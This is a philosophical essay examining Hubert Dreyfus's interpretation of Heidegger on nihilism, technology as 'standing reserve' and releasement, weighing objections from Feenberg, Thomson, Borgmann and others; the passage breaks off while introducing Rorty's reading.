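# Hubert Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger on technology, nihilism and a free relation to devices

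## Nihilism as the loss of shared differences that matter

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for almost fifty years. He was known as a critic of artificial intelligence research and, according to the Harvard Philosophy Department's *In Memoriam* (2017), as the interpreter who introduced most English-speaking philosophers to Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the German author of *Being and Time* (1927). Three of his essays deal with Heidegger's later writing on technology. The earliest is *Heidegger on the connection between nihilism, art, technology, and politics* (1993), which a 2017 reprint dates to 1992 and retitles slightly, putting "Technology" before "Art". *Heidegger on Gaining a Free Relation to Technology* was in print by 1997, when Dreyfus and Charles Spinosa published *Highway Bridges and Feasts*. All three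 essays ask how people can keep using technical devices without coming to understand everything, including themselves, in technological terms. Dreyfus's answer starts from the claim that the modern West is losing the differences that used to matter to everyone in it, a loss he calls nihilism.

### The styrofoam cup and the teacup

The diagnosis depends on an understanding of being, by which Dreyfus means the background sense of what counts as a thing, as a person and as real. People carry this sense in their practices and mostly could not put it into words.

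Dreyfus uses two drinking vessels to introduce what he calls an understanding of being, the way things, selves and society fit together. Someone who wants a hot drink uses a styrofoam cup and throws it away. A delicate Japanese teacup keeps tea hot less well and needs washing and protecting, yet families hand it down for its beauty and social meaning. Dreyfus remarks that it is hard to picture a tea ceremony around a styrofoam cup. Each way of treating cups also fits a way of being a person and a way of doing politics. People who constantly strive to satisfy their desires will want a disposable cup, and will tend to see politics as bargaining between individual desires. People who prize contentment and sociability will look after an old teacup and seek consensus in politics.

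People learn shared practices without being taught them outright. One example is how far they stand from a friend, a stranger or a business partner. Parents cannot explain the pattern because they do not know it either. When a child stands too close, the parents feel uneasy and back away, and eventually the child picks up the pattern. Most people notice it only abroad, where strangers in North Africa seem to stand too close and friends in Scandinavia too far away.

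"Clearing" (*Lichtung*, in ordinary German a gap in a forest) is Heidegger's word for the openness in which things and people can show up at all. "In the midst of beings as a whole an open place occurs," he wrote, and only this open place gives human beings access to other things and to themselves. Dreyfus holds that people gain an understanding of being by growing up among shared practices, and that this understanding creates the clearing. Other readers order the understanding and the clearing differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, a clearing holds back other possible ways for things to be, so that the remaining ones look natural, and the Heidegger scholar Mark Wrathall treats this holding back as what lets a new understanding of being take hold. The order matters little for the diagnosis of nihilism, because on both accounts people find themselves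 in a clearing that none of them designed.

The Japanese half of the comparison is thin as anthropology. Dreyfus writes only of what "we can suppose" the Japanese understanding to be. In a later essay, *Heidegger's Ontology of Art* (2005), he contrasts American mothers, who lay babies on their stomachs and so get them moving, with Japanese mothers, who lay them on their backs and so keep them calm. He then calls his own picture of the two cultures a caricature. The example still works, because it only has to show that handling things, being a person and living together can fit together. The claim that a whole nation has exactly one such fit is much bigger, and much of what Dreyfus goes on to argue about nihilism depends on it.

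### Six epochs

Around 1930 Heidegger came to think that the West's understanding of being has a history. Dreyfus and Spinosa find roughly six epochs in it, and set them out most clearly in *Further Reflections on Heidegger, Technology, and the Everyday* (2003):

1. *Physis*: things, people and gods spring forth on their own, like wild nature.
2. *Poiesis*, or nurturing: things need help to come forth.
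3. *Res*: things are finished works that stand on their own.
4. Creation: all beings are creatures of a creator God.
5. The modern age: things are objects, set over against stable, autonomous subjects whose desires they satisfy.
6. The technological understanding of being: everything, people included, shows up as a resource.

This count of epochs is their own. In the passage of "The Origin of the Work of Art" that Dreyfus quotes in 2005, Heidegger names a Greek beginning, a medieval change in which beings became God's creation, and a modern change in which they became objects open to calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "four or five" epochs (Greek, Roman, Christian, modern, technological), but it starts from Plato and treats the earlier Greek thinkers separately, so much of the disagreement is about where to begin.

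The American pragmatist Richard Rorty made the more serious complaint that Heidegger's history of being is vacuous because Heidegger does not check it against ordinary historical events. Heidegger's defenders usually reply that he worked mainly from the great philosophers, whose doctrines he took to express their age's sense of being more clearly than events do. This defence helps Heidegger more than Dreyfus. If an understanding of being is found in how people stand, cook and drink, then Aquinas is at best indirect evidence for what a medieval miller took a thing to be, and Dreyfus offers very little other evidence about millers.

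### Nihilism and detached reflection

Dreyfus takes the word "nihilism" from Nietzsche, who used it for a loss of meaning or direction, and defines it more exactly as the levelling of all meaningful differences. If the levelling were complete, no private or public issue would be significant, and nothing would have authority over people or demand a commitment from them. In an age free of nihilism, he writes in the 1993 essay, everyone agrees that certain questions are important, "even if they violently disagree" about the answers. In his own time, by contrast, he sees less and less to distinguish one political party, religious community or social cause from the next.

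The complaint comes from Søren Kierkegaard, whom Dreyfus revered. In *The Present Age* (1846), Kierkegaard described a time in which authority was vanishing and people swung between lethargy and excitement because everything had become indifferent to them. He thought a person becomes someone in particular by acting on what life has handed them, for example as the lover of a particular woman or the follower of a particular cause. Detached reflection works against this, because whoever steps back to weigh a commitment sees it as one possibility among several, none of which feels binding. Kierkegaard's remedy was to commit oneself unconditionally anyway, even though nothing in the cosmos backs the commitment. Once a person defines themselves by it, some things matter more to them than others, and life becomes serious again.

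Dreyfus doubts that one person can do this alone. In a culture that admires self-sufficiency and rational choice, people see a committed individual as a workaholic or "a woman who loves too much". Without some shared sense of what is worth pursuing, a commitment starts to look like craziness. On Dreyfus's reading, Heidegger differs from Kierkegaard here because he attributes the lack of commitment not simply to individual failure but to a modern world that holds little that could inspire and sustain it. In his 1936 lectures on Nietzsche, Heidegger puts the point more generally, agreeing with Nietzsche that there is no longer any goal in which the forces of a people's historical existence can cohere. Dreyfus supplies the list of what has lost its authority (gods, heroes, the acts of statesmen, the words of great thinkers) as a gloss.

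### Why choosing values does not help

Heidegger held that thinking of one's deepest concerns as values is itself nihilism. "No one dies for mere values," he wrote. Dreyfus reconstructs Heidegger's reasoning as a short history. For Plato, the good draws people to it whatever their interests and desires. With the Enlightenment, values become objects separate from a person, who chooses among them, and a value then has no claim on anyone who has not adopted it. Nietzsche takes the last step by holding that people posit their values. But whoever can posit a value can also "unposit" it, and what people can cancel at will has no authority over them. Recovering the old values or choosing better ones therefore cannot cure nihilism, because the chosen values would lack authority too.

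Dreyfus moves too quickly from the claim that people choose something to the claim that it has no authority over them. People choose to marry and to make promises, and are still bound by them. Dreyfus does not discuss such cases, but his view suggests a reply. He locates what matters in "that on the basis of which" people choose, and nobody chose the practice of promising, which already existed and gives a promise its force. That seems right about promises, but it also means his criticism applies to fewer cases, because someone who says they value honesty may well be reporting something that grips them rather than something they picked.

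Dreyfus's positive claim is stronger and harder to accept. He holds that cultural practices give life meaning only as long as they stay unarticulated, and that what is most important in people's lives "should not be accessible to critical reflection". The more people spell out their know-how, the more they call it into question and the weaker its hold on them becomes. He may be right, but some practices should lose their hold, and Dreyfus gives no way to tell which.

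When people no longer share a sense of what matters, they turn inward. Heidegger had already noticed that "religious experience" replaces the gods once they are gone, and that "lived experience" as such becomes what counts. Dreyfus extends the point to art, sex and education, and to people who try everything from drugs to meditation in search of a peak experience. He counts this as the last stage of nihilism because it completes the levelling of differences. Even prayer and drug use become comparable when people judge both only by the intensity of the experience. But an experience, however much "zing" it has, gives people no basis for ordering the rest of their lives, whereas the holy was once something outside the self that had a claim on it.

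Dreyfus cites *Habits of the Heart* (1985), a study by Robert Bellah and colleagues of individualism and commitment in American life, in an endnote as evidence that private experience disappoints in this way. A single study of the United States is weak evidence for a claim about the West.

### The temple and the cathedral

Levelling erases differences that once mattered. Dreyfus thinks background practices alone do not make differences matter; something has to gather those practices and make them visible to people. Heidegger called anything that does this a work of art, and his example was the Greek temple, around which "victory and disgrace, endurance and decline" took on the shape of a destiny. Dreyfus calls such a thing a "cultural paradigm" and adds the example of the medieval cathedral, which showed Christians salvation and damnation as the two directions a life could take, so that someone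 could become a saint or a sinner. Under either paradigm, he says, people could tell where they stood and how they had to act.

Dreyfus holds that the same conduct literally counts as a different kind of life under a different paradigm. He says there could have been no saints in ancient Greece, only weak people who let others walk all over them, and that a Greek hero in the Middle Ages would have been a prideful sinner who denied his dependence on God.

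Dreyfus draws on two writers to explain how this works. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz described the Balinese cockfight as a story the Balinese tell themselves about themselves, and insisted that such events help create a sensibility as well as reflect one. Dreyfus takes the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, along with the idea that people can follow an example without having a rule. For more than two centuries, physicists knew they were doing good science to the extent that their work resembled Newton's *Principia*, and they could agree on this without spelling out what the resemblance was. Dreyfus applies the point to the temple. If it had merely symbolised a set of beliefs, the Greeks could have written the beliefs down and done without the building. They needed the building because they shared practices rather than a set of beliefs that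 could be written down.

A community tries to make its paradigm explicit and extend it to everything. Heidegger called this tendency the "world" of the work, and the work's resistance to it the "earth". Interpreters argue over the work's meaning without ever settling it, and on Dreyfus's account this conflict gives a culture a history. His modern example is the United States Constitution.

The borrowing from Kuhn has its limits. Physicists share a training and a narrow set of problems, and they can go home in the evening; a paradigm for a whole culture has to reach people who share neither. In his 2005 notes Dreyfus concedes that the cockfight glamorises only the role of the men. The temple has its own embarrassment, which he mentions without comment: the Greeks who saw their world in its light were heroes and slaves. That difference certainly mattered to everyone. So a culture can be free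 of nihilism and still be cruel, and an argument that nihilism is bad is not yet an argument for whatever would end it. (Heidegger's own politics, and his hope for a new god, make the point uncomfortably concrete.)

### Many commitments and no shared one

A city might consist of devout Catholics and equally devout chamber musicians, each group gripped by its own cause and bored by the other's. Dreyfus's account gives reasons both for and against calling this city nihilistic. Many things there have authority and demand commitment, so differences have not been levelled. But no question is important to all the inhabitants.

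Dreyfus's remark about the workaholic shows that a commitment has to be shared with others, but not that the whole society has to share it. In 1993 he supports the stronger claim with a view he attributes to Heidegger, that Westerners became the kind of beings they are in fifth-century Greece and that such beings remain in nihilism unless they have one centre. This argument is weak, because a culture that has had a series of centres may still be able to live without one. The start of the series also counts against this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Greek thinkers' uniform understanding of being emerged from an earlier "polytheist or pluralist" one. Dreyfus himself notes in 2005 that the Greeks of the temple, whom presumably nobody would call nihilists, did not yet have a unified understanding of being.

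By the time of *Gaining a Free Relation*, Dreyfus is much less sure. He asks whether the need for a single community might be "romantic nostalgia" and admits that it is hard to know how one could decide. He then makes a smaller claim, that those who, like Rorty, are content with local enclaves in an impersonal society still have to explain what holds each enclave together. He suspects that each will need its own local paradigm. The musicians could readily agree to that. Judging by an endorsement on its publisher's page, Iain Thomson's *Heidegger, Art, and Postmodernity* (2011) goes further in the same direction. The endorsement praises the book for meeting technological nihilism with a pluralism free of "nostalgia for a single meaning of being".

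A narrower worry remains. Levelling may continue in the public life between the enclaves, where Catholicism and chamber music both count as preferences, and members may slowly come to see their own cause as outsiders do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the evidence since 1993 is mixed. American political parties, for example, have grown further apart. By Dreyfus's criterion, that is a sign of health only if the two sides are fighting over the same question.

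### A fact about practices or a mood

Kierkegaard found levelling far advanced in 1846, Nietzsche in the 1880s, Heidegger in 1936 and Dreyfus in 1993. These repeated reports of a nearly complete collapse raise the suspicion that it is mostly a mood among writers. Heidegger did not always think levelling was special to the present. Dreyfus points out that in *Being and Time* Heidegger writes as if it were as old as tools.

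Dreyfus presents Heidegger's history as an interpretation that has to make sense of more details than its rivals do and illuminate people's sense of emptiness, "if we have one". He takes seriously the suspicion that this emptiness comes from personal and social problems rather than from the lack of a shared centre. One possible test would be to wait for a perfected welfare state and see how people feel. Defenders of the Enlightenment expect the distress to go away. Heidegger ought to expect it to grow, but he makes no such prediction. He feared that everyone might become healthy and happy and forget that anything was missing, which for him would be the darkest night of nihilism.

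Dreyfus argues in the same essay that the distress people feel now is the best sign that some meaningful practices survive, since without them nobody would be distressed. No survey of moods could count against this view, because distress means that nihilism is incomplete and contentment may mean that it is complete. Heidegger admitted as much in a letter to a student, which Dreyfus quotes. He wrote that he could provide "no credentials" for what he said, though he denied that it was arbitrary.

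If there is a fact here, it has to show in what people do with things and with one another. Dreyfus also recognizes that detached reflection cannot be the whole cause of nihilism. There is always some clearing, and its background practices are always partly beyond reflection, so reflection cannot have removed them all. Something must be wrong with the practices themselves that leads people to overlook them and look for values instead.

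## Technology as flexible ordering for its own sake

Dreyfus traces the fault in modern practices to *Gestell* (usually translated as "enframing"), Heidegger's name for the essence of modern technology. Dreyfus calls it the technological understanding of being, the last of the six epochs. In this epoch, people order resources, including themselves, ever more flexibly and efficiently, just for the sake of doing so. Heidegger calls such resources *Bestand*, or "standing reserve", meaning whatever stands by "on call for a further ordering".

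Most people think of technology as a neutral means to whatever ends its users choose. Heidegger grants that this definition, "a means and a human activity", is correct, but it does not distinguish modern technology from older kinds. Technology in that sense is as old as civilization, as Dreyfus notes in *Gaining a Free Relation*, and the definition fits an ox-drawn plough as well as a power grid. Heidegger also thought that it encourages a futile response. People who see technology as a tool will naturally try to control it more tightly when it causes trouble, and for Heidegger this "will to mastery" is itself technological. Taken strictly, that would rule out every practical remedy. Dreyfus takes it less strictly, and calls cleaning up the environment "of course, also necessary".

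### Fireplace, stove and furnace

A darker view is that technology is domination, in which human subjects bring a world of objects under their control to satisfy their desires. Dreyfus and Spinosa say that Heidegger himself long saw the danger this way. They quote a 1940 text in which he wrote that man "lies at the bottom of all beings", and so at the bottom of everything people treat as an object.

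Dreyfus and Spinosa turn to the American philosopher Albert Borgmann for the best account of this side of Heidegger's thinking. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Borgmann distinguished things from devices. In a house without central heating, he writes, the fireplace was a centre of warmth, light and daily practices. Somebody had to find the right wood, split it and keep the fire going, and the family ate beside it. A central heating plant delivers only the warmth. Dreyfus and Spinosa put the stove between the two, in a series where getting warm takes less and less skill and attention. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg sums up Borgmann's principle that a device separates the commodity from the context and means of its delivery. Feenberg's example of the old-fashioned way to heat a house is the wood stove, with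 its trips to the woodpile, so the line between thing and device seems to depend on what one compares.

Dreyfus and Spinosa read Borgmann's device as still belonging to a world of subjects and objects, because even an automatic furnace serves someone who wants to be warm. Borgmann went further in *Crossing the Postmodern Divide* (1992), where he describes a shift from rigid structures such as railroad bridges to flexible goods such as a different shoe for each sport, then to information, and finally to simulators that offer an improved reality "entirely subject to my desire". Meanwhile, the person at the controls is reduced to "a point of arbitrary desires". Objects and people with lasting commitments have disappeared by this stage, but desire still drives the process. Dreyfus and Spinosa think that the later Heidegger dropped even the assumption that desire drives technology.

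### Subject and object as resources

Their case rests on a few passages. In 1946 Heidegger wrote that the division into human subject and objective world is a consequence of technology's nature, "and not the other way around". In "The Question Concerning Technology", he called modern technology "something completely different" and held that a resource "no longer stands over against us as object". (*Gegenstand*, the German for object, literally means what stands against.) In "Science and Reflection" he wrote that both subject and object "are sucked up as standing-reserves". This last phrase is the strongest evidence because it puts people in the same position as things.

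Heidegger's example is an airliner, which Dreyfus explains is "a flexible and efficient cog in the transportation system" rather than an object. To the airline, it is available capacity, and another aircraft would do as well. Dreyfus adds that the passengers are "presumably" resources for filling the planes. The addition is his own, though Heidegger did call man "the most important raw material". More than ten years earlier, *Between Technē and Technology* (Dreyfus, 1984) had identified the end point of such ordering as "a world system under the feedback control of cybernetics", the science of self-regulating systems.

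Dreyfus illustrates the human side with HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his version, someone asks whether HAL is happy, and HAL replies that it is using all its capacities to the maximum and that a rational entity could desire nothing more. Dreyfus slightly misremembers the scene. In the film, an interviewer asks HAL about frustration, and HAL answers, "I am putting myself to the fullest possible use." The real line fits Dreyfus's argument better, since a resource is there for use. He finds the same ideal in the human potential movement, whose followers developed their abilities for the sake of developing them, not to serve God, society or even a calling.

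The passages do not support quite as clean a break as Dreyfus and Spinosa want when they deny that the new technology is the culmination of the subject's control over objects. In the sentence about standing reserves, Heidegger also writes that the subject-object relation now reaches its "pure" character for the first time, which sounds very like a culmination. Dreyfus's former student Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology’s Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), treats the new technology as continuous with that control. He calls enframing "subjectivism squared" because people who had learned to master objects turned the same techniques on themselves and became one more thing to optimise. According to Thomson, Heidegger first recognised this in Nazi eugenics. This reading has the advantage of explaining how a drive that began with people's desires could outlast them.

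### From electricity to information

Heidegger's model of a technological device was a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which unlocks the river's energy, then transforms, stores, distributes and switches it about "ever anew". Dreyfus and Spinosa find the example imperfect because electricity, whatever route it takes through the grid, ends up as light, heat or motion that someone wants. Information can be broken up, recombined and passed on endlessly, without reaching a final use. They maintain that Heidegger therefore came to take the computer's handling of information as his model. They support this with two page references to texts they date to 1959, without quoting them.

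But their objection to electricity as an example also applies to information, because people look up a train time to catch a train. The only difference is that much information is processed further before anyone uses it, if anyone ever does.

As evidence that the change has reached ordinary life, Dreyfus and Spinosa cite a talk at Berkeley in which the computer scientist Terry Winograd contrasted the culture of the library with that of information retrieval:

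| Library | Information retrieval |
|---|---|
| Careful selection: good editions, authentic texts, catalogue cards that help a reader judge | Access to everything: as many editions as possible, available texts, training on search engines |
| Classification by the stable standards of a discipline | Diversification: ease of use, and links that follow any line of curiosity |
| Permanent collections of fixed texts, for browsing | Dynamic collections of texts that evolve together, for surfing |

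Dreyfus and Spinosa conclude that the reader has changed along with the collection. They describe the library's reader as a subject who wanted a fuller and more reliable model of the world, and the search engine's user as "a protean being", open to ever new horizons. Winograd's contrasts support only the claim that the collection has changed. A historian using a search engine may want a reliable account of the world as much as her predecessor at the card catalogue did.

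Dreyfus and Spinosa rely on Sherry Turkle's study of people's lives online, *Life on the Screen* (1995), for their claim about selves. Her main example is the MUD (Multi-User Dungeon), a virtual space where players write their own characters, rewrite them at will and sometimes turn one into another with the command "morph". Dreyfus and Spinosa think Turkle conflates two findings. Some players try out roles to discover who they are, which is an old-fashioned subject's search for self-knowledge. Others keep several selves going without combining them, and identity then becomes so fluid, Turkle writes, that it "strains the limits of the notion". Only this second group fits the technological understanding of being, and Dreyfus and Spinosa do not say how many players belonged to it.

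Feenberg studied a very different online group in 1995, in which nobody was morphing. About 500 patients and carers read a discussion board on ALS, a fatal paralysing disease, and dozens took an active part. They wrote about dependency, sex and dying, perhaps more frankly than they would have face to face, and drew up a list of priorities for the ALS Society of America. Feenberg also notes that engineers had designed the internet and the French network Teletel to distribute data, and that users turned both into places to talk. Teletel quickly became the world's largest electronic meeting place for singles. The networks of the 1990s are therefore evidence of what their users wanted, as well as of how the networks affected them.

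Dreyfus and Spinosa's remaining evidence is weaker. They cite a *New York Times* article on people who reinvent themselves instead of growing up, and "hot groups", teams that work together intensely and then break up, like the one that created Apple's Macintosh. But that team made a finished object that customers wanted, which fits the usual account of subjects and objects. Dreyfus and Spinosa present much of their account as a forecast, and later events support it only partly. Facebook asks its users to keep one account under their everyday name, which is the opposite of how a MUD works. But someone who adjusts that one profile every week to attract more followers is closer to a resource being enhanced than most MUD players were.

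### Buying a CD

Dreyfus and Spinosa also give a more ordinary example of living as a resource. A group of teenagers wants a new CD. The one with the car matters most until they reach the shop, then the one with the money, and finally the one with the CD player. Meanwhile, the others do whatever helps at the moment, such as reading maps, carrying things or making wisecracks, and get better at it. Someone who lived this way all the time would not think of their skills as belonging together in one life. They would understand themselves only in terms of whichever skill the situation required.

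Yet the teenagers want a CD, and that desire unifies the outing and determines when it is over. Dreyfus and Spinosa allow that occasionally satisfying a desire might be "some small part" of such a life, but in their own example it is the main part. Their prediction that desires will give way to "the thrill of the moment" has the same problem, because people who pursue thrills have desires.

Optimisation that serves no one's desire may seem to make no sense, because to optimise is to get as much as possible of something, and somebody has to decide what. Efficiency compares an output with the resources used to produce it, so the output has to be specified. Adding flexibility as a goal does not specify it, and flexibility often conflicts with efficiency. For example, an airline that keeps spare aircraft for emergencies is more flexible, but its accountants see the spare aircraft as waste.

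The idea does make sense for a system. Suppose an airline fills its seats to pay for more aircraft, buys aircraft to open more routes, and opens routes to fill more seats. Each department's target serves another department's, and nobody has chosen an overall goal. This fits Dreyfus's description of "a system which no one directs". Thomson traces the idea to Heidegger's reading of Nietzsche, in which everything is force struggling with force, as in evolution or a competitive market, and the struggle serves only to keep the forces circulating. The passengers still want to get to Lisbon, but the airline now forecasts and stimulates their desires to fill seats, and nobody judges the system by whether it satisfies them. That is enough to meet Dreyfus's definition. He and Spinosa also claim that desiring subjects disappear, but neither the teenagers nor the MUDs support this stronger claim.

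### The danger

For Heidegger, the greatest danger is that calculative thinking, which plans and reckons with everything as available, might one day be "accepted and practiced as the only way of thinking". Dreyfus separates this from ecological destruction, nuclear danger and consumerism, which he regards as serious but different problems. The danger lies in losing every other way of thinking, so a hospital manager who counts occupied beds is not dangerous in this sense. The danger would be complete if nobody in the hospital, patients included, could see sitting with a dying man as anything but the use of a bed and an hour of staff time.

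The danger would therefore be greatest if technology solved all of people's problems. Heidegger feared that healthy, happy world as nihilism's darkest night, and Dreyfus says the technological understanding of being would reach its "distressing culmination" in a perfectly ordered society devoted to the welfare of all. He and Spinosa describe human beings as world disclosers, who use equipment and shared practices to open different contexts in which things make sense. People who could only optimise would lose all but one of these contexts. Thomson adds that gene editing might make this loss permanent, on purpose or by accident.

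A utilitarian will ask who is harmed if everyone is content. Dreyfus cannot point to suffering, since nobody suffers once the technological ordering is complete. He has to hold that losing the capacity is bad in itself, much as many people would refuse a drug that made them permanently happy but incapable of curiosity. That intuition has some force, but one can share it without accepting any of Heidegger's history of being.

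### One essence and many technologies

Feenberg objects to the idea that technology has a single essence. He calls Heidegger an essentialist, meaning someone who explains a historical phenomenon by a few abstract properties that stand outside history. At Heidegger's level of abstraction, he writes, electricity, atom bombs, farming techniques and the Holocaust are all expressions of the same enframing. Feenberg also argues that if enframing is an attitude, people could free themselves without changing a single machine, which a generation of environmental action seems to refute. But if it lies in the design of the machines, Heidegger ought to offer some guide to better designs, and he offers none.

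Feenberg, in *Heidegger and Marcuse*, denies that only modern technology treats things as raw material. Heidegger's example of ancient craft is a silver chalice, whose maker gathers material, form and meaning into one object. But somebody had to mine the silver, tearing it from its surroundings and reducing it to a useful substance. And modern engineers fit their materials to ethical, aesthetic and social requirements. Feenberg concludes that all technical work both reduces things and gives them a new place in social life, and that people can change how it does this.

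Feenberg's book *Questioning Technology* (1999) gives an example from computing. Early computers worked by typed commands, which suited the programmers who used them. As other people began using computers, graphical interfaces came to represent the values of this wider public. Once a design has settled, people no longer notice the choices behind it, and the technology looks inevitable. Feenberg wants the people who live with technologies to have a permanent say in their design.

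Thomson (2000) reviewed the book in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, replying that Heidegger uses "essence" as a verb, for the way things show up in a given age. That way has changed before and may change again. The essence of technology is, in Heidegger's phrase, nothing technological, just as treeness is not a tree. Thomson offers the Amish as an example of practical criteria. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it builds solidarity or pulls them apart, and they leave their cell phones in the outhouse overnight. He concedes that Heidegger thought too little of democracy to leave room for democratic design, but says that for Heidegger, democratising technology merely to control it would be an attempt to turn postmodern resources into modern subjects.

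In *The ontic and the ontological in Heidegger's philosophy of technology*, Feenberg (2000) granted several of these points but not the main one, about how particular technologies (the "ontic" level) relate to the understanding of being (the "ontological" level). Casil quotes both sides in *On Heidegger’s Concept of Freedom*. Thomson holds that everyday decisions almost always stay within limits set by the current understanding of being, and Feenberg answers that "the ontic strikes back at the ontological". Casil sides with Heidegger but admits that Thomson never explains exactly why Feenberg's criticism stays at the ontic level.

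Thomson refutes the charge that Heidegger treats the essence of technology as timeless, but his reply does not help anyone tell a good power station from a bad one. Dreyfus cannot easily say that this does not matter, because he holds that people absorb an understanding of being through what they do with cups and other ordinary things. He and Spinosa also explain the new kind of self partly by the spread of the internet. If devices can train people to live as resources, differently designed devices could presumably train them to live otherwise, which is very nearly Feenberg's point.

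Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, think the debate stalled because each camp read the distinction between ontic and ontological in its own way. They also blame Heidegger's defenders, including Dreyfus and Thomson, for answering with obscure texts and undervaluing the study of particular technologies. They propose starting from freedom, which both camps want. People always find themselves within a "horizon", which is roughly what Dreyfus calls an understanding of being. A student who uses AI to outline a course paper already understands screens, keyboards and Wi-Fi. If the program stops loading, the student's attention shifts from the screen to the library's information desk. Horizons shift like this all the time, and there have been several in history, none of them final. Li and Hu conclude that people can always choose another, and that enframing is dangerous because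 it hides the alternatives.

The example does not support that conclusion. When the student gets up to ask about the Wi-Fi, he changes his task, but his understanding of what things are stays the same; the information desk is as much a resource to him as the screen was. Li and Hu themselves quote Heidegger's statement that the unconcealment in which people meet things "is never a human handiwork". People have lived under different understandings of being, but it does not follow that anyone ever chose one. If people could choose an understanding, they could also drop it just as easily, which is the weakness Dreyfus found in chosen values. Li and Hu give good reasons to think that enframing is not a fate, but a freedom to choose among horizons does not answer Feenberg's question of which designs to prefer.

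## Releasement: using devices without being ruled by them

In his 1955 *Memorial Address*, Heidegger complained that radio and television kept country people "chained" day and night, but he also called it foolish to attack technology blindly. He thought people could say yes to using devices while denying them "the right to dominate us". He named this attitude releasement (*Gelassenheit*), a word he knew from the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart. People who have it let devices into their daily life and yet leave them outside, as things that depend on "something higher". When Dreyfus quotes Heidegger's sentence, he adds in brackets that the something higher is the clearing.

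The addition matters to the argument of *Gaining a Free Relation*, which Dreyfus and Wrathall (2002), in *Heidegger Reexamined*, reprinted from a 1995 collection. The argument has four steps:

1. People can use technical devices without having the technological understanding of being.
2. That understanding is a historical clearing, which people receive and did not make.
3. Whoever recognises this in practice has already stepped outside it, because they see that what matters most in their life cannot be enhanced.
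4. They can then judge each device on its merits.

### The television and the household gods

Dreyfus supports the first step with an example of his own, Japan, where the television set and the household gods "share the same shelf". In the 1993 essay he says that traditional practices survive there alongside high-tech production and consumption, and concludes that the Japanese can "enjoy technology" without adopting the technological understanding of being. By 1995 he describes these practices as a whole "non-technological understanding of being". The shelf shows at most that the practices survive, because a country that was gradually losing them could have the same shelf. Dreyfus mentions in passing that the Western understanding of being has "interfered with" the Japanese one.

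Dreyfus's argument also has a consistency problem. Americans keep up old friendships and drink local wine in a country full of power stations, but Dreyfus calls these practices marginal and does not conclude that Americans have escaped the technological understanding of being. He would need a reason to treat the Japanese altar as more than marginal, such as evidence about whether families keep the altar or the device when they move to a flat with room for only one.

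His picture of a passive, contented Japan, which he later admitted was a caricature, also leaves out the country's factories. By the time he wrote, Toyota had spent decades perfecting just-in-time production, and manufacturers elsewhere were copying it. The method delivers parts to the assembly line only when workers need them, which makes it perhaps the purest case of flexible and efficient ordering.

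The first step still holds in a modest form. It requires only that some people can use devices without treating everything as a resource, and the Amish, who may try out a device for years before accepting it, show that this is possible. But the Japan example offers little guidance to Dreyfus's readers. If the example works, it shows people who never lost their older practices, whereas he thinks Westerners have to rethink their whole history to free themselves.

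### What recognition can do

Dreyfus calls the technological understanding of being "our destiny" but not "our fate", because it has been building up since Plato but is not inevitable. Juan Solernó, who translated the essay into Spanish as *Cómo lograr una relación libre con la técnica según Heidegger* (Dreyfus, 2024), explains in a note that destiny, unlike fate, involves the decisions that brought someone to their present situation. That definition fits a single life better than Dreyfus's history, in which nobody chose the technological understanding. Dreyfus wrote in 1993 that "the drive to control everything is precisely what we do not control".

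He expects people to feel grateful for the technological clearing once they see it this way, since without it nothing would show up as anything and no action would make sense. But this reason would apply to any clearing, so it doesn't show that people should be glad to have this particular one. Similarly, someone who speaks only one language depends on it for everything they say, but may still find that it lacks words they need.

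The argument depends mostly on its third step. In the technological understanding, everything is open to ordering and enhancement. But people simply find themselves with that understanding and cannot order or enhance it. Anyone who really sees that at least this one thing cannot be ordered has stopped believing that everything is a resource. The reasoning is good up to this point, but Dreyfus then makes the much bigger claim that "what is most important in our lives" cannot be enhanced. He presumably means that nothing could matter to anyone without a clearing. But the same is true of oxygen, which few people would call the most important thing in their lives.

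It is also doubtful that recognition changes what people do. An airline manager could read the essay at the weekend, agree with all of it and go back to filling seats on Monday. Dreyfus excludes this case by requiring that people realise the point "in our practices, of course, not just in our heads". The requirement is sensible, but it makes the claim that recognition changes practice close to true by definition. If the realisation has to show in how someone lives, it is the change in practice and cannot also cause it. On his account, taking part in things causes the change. At a celebratory meal, people find that the occasion draws them in and they are not controlling it, and he thinks even a highway bridge can have this effect.

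The freedom people gain in the fourth step is modest. They neither pursue efficiency as their only goal nor always resist it, and they can "discuss the pros and cons" of each case. Parents who have never heard of Heidegger do this when they argue about buying a ten-year-old a phone. Discussing pros and cons is also a kind of calculation, but Heidegger feared calculation only as the sole way of thinking, so the difference must lie in what counts as a pro. One parent might ask whether the phone will help with homework, while another asks whether the child will still get bored enough to knock on a neighbour's door. Dreyfus's argument makes room for the second question but does not settle how much weight it should get.

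### How the danger becomes what saves

Dreyfus expects the change to come suddenly, in a "Gestalt switch", unlike the slow work of cleaning up the environment. The term comes from the psychology of perception. For example, someone looking at the duck-rabbit drawing can see a duck and then suddenly a rabbit, although no line has moved. Heidegger wrote that "the selfsame danger is, when it is *as* the danger, the saving power".

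The technological understanding is dangerous because people take it for the way things are, and so cannot see that there were ever other ways to understand them. Recognizing this danger removes it, because anyone who sees the danger has seen that the technological understanding is one among several.

The duck-rabbit tends to flip back, however, and it flips for one viewer at a time. In the 1993 essay, Dreyfus uses "gestalt switch" for two different events. It first means recognising the technological understanding for what it is. Two pages later it means a change in a whole culture's sense of reality, which only a "new god" could bring about. A reader might manage the recognition alone, but could not change a culture that way.

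### Rorty's reading and the holding pattern

Dreyfus distinguishes two readings of Heidegger, which differ on whether it is enough to recognize technology as a clearing. He uses Rorty to represent the more relaxed reading, on which people who recognize this find technology as good as any other clearing. On this view, getting the most out of oneself and everything else is fine, as long as nobody thinks the nature of reality makes efficiency the only end. Dreyfus does not quote Rorty in either essay, and in 1993 he mentions him on this point only in an endnote, so the position is best taken as Dreyfus's own sketch of an opponent.

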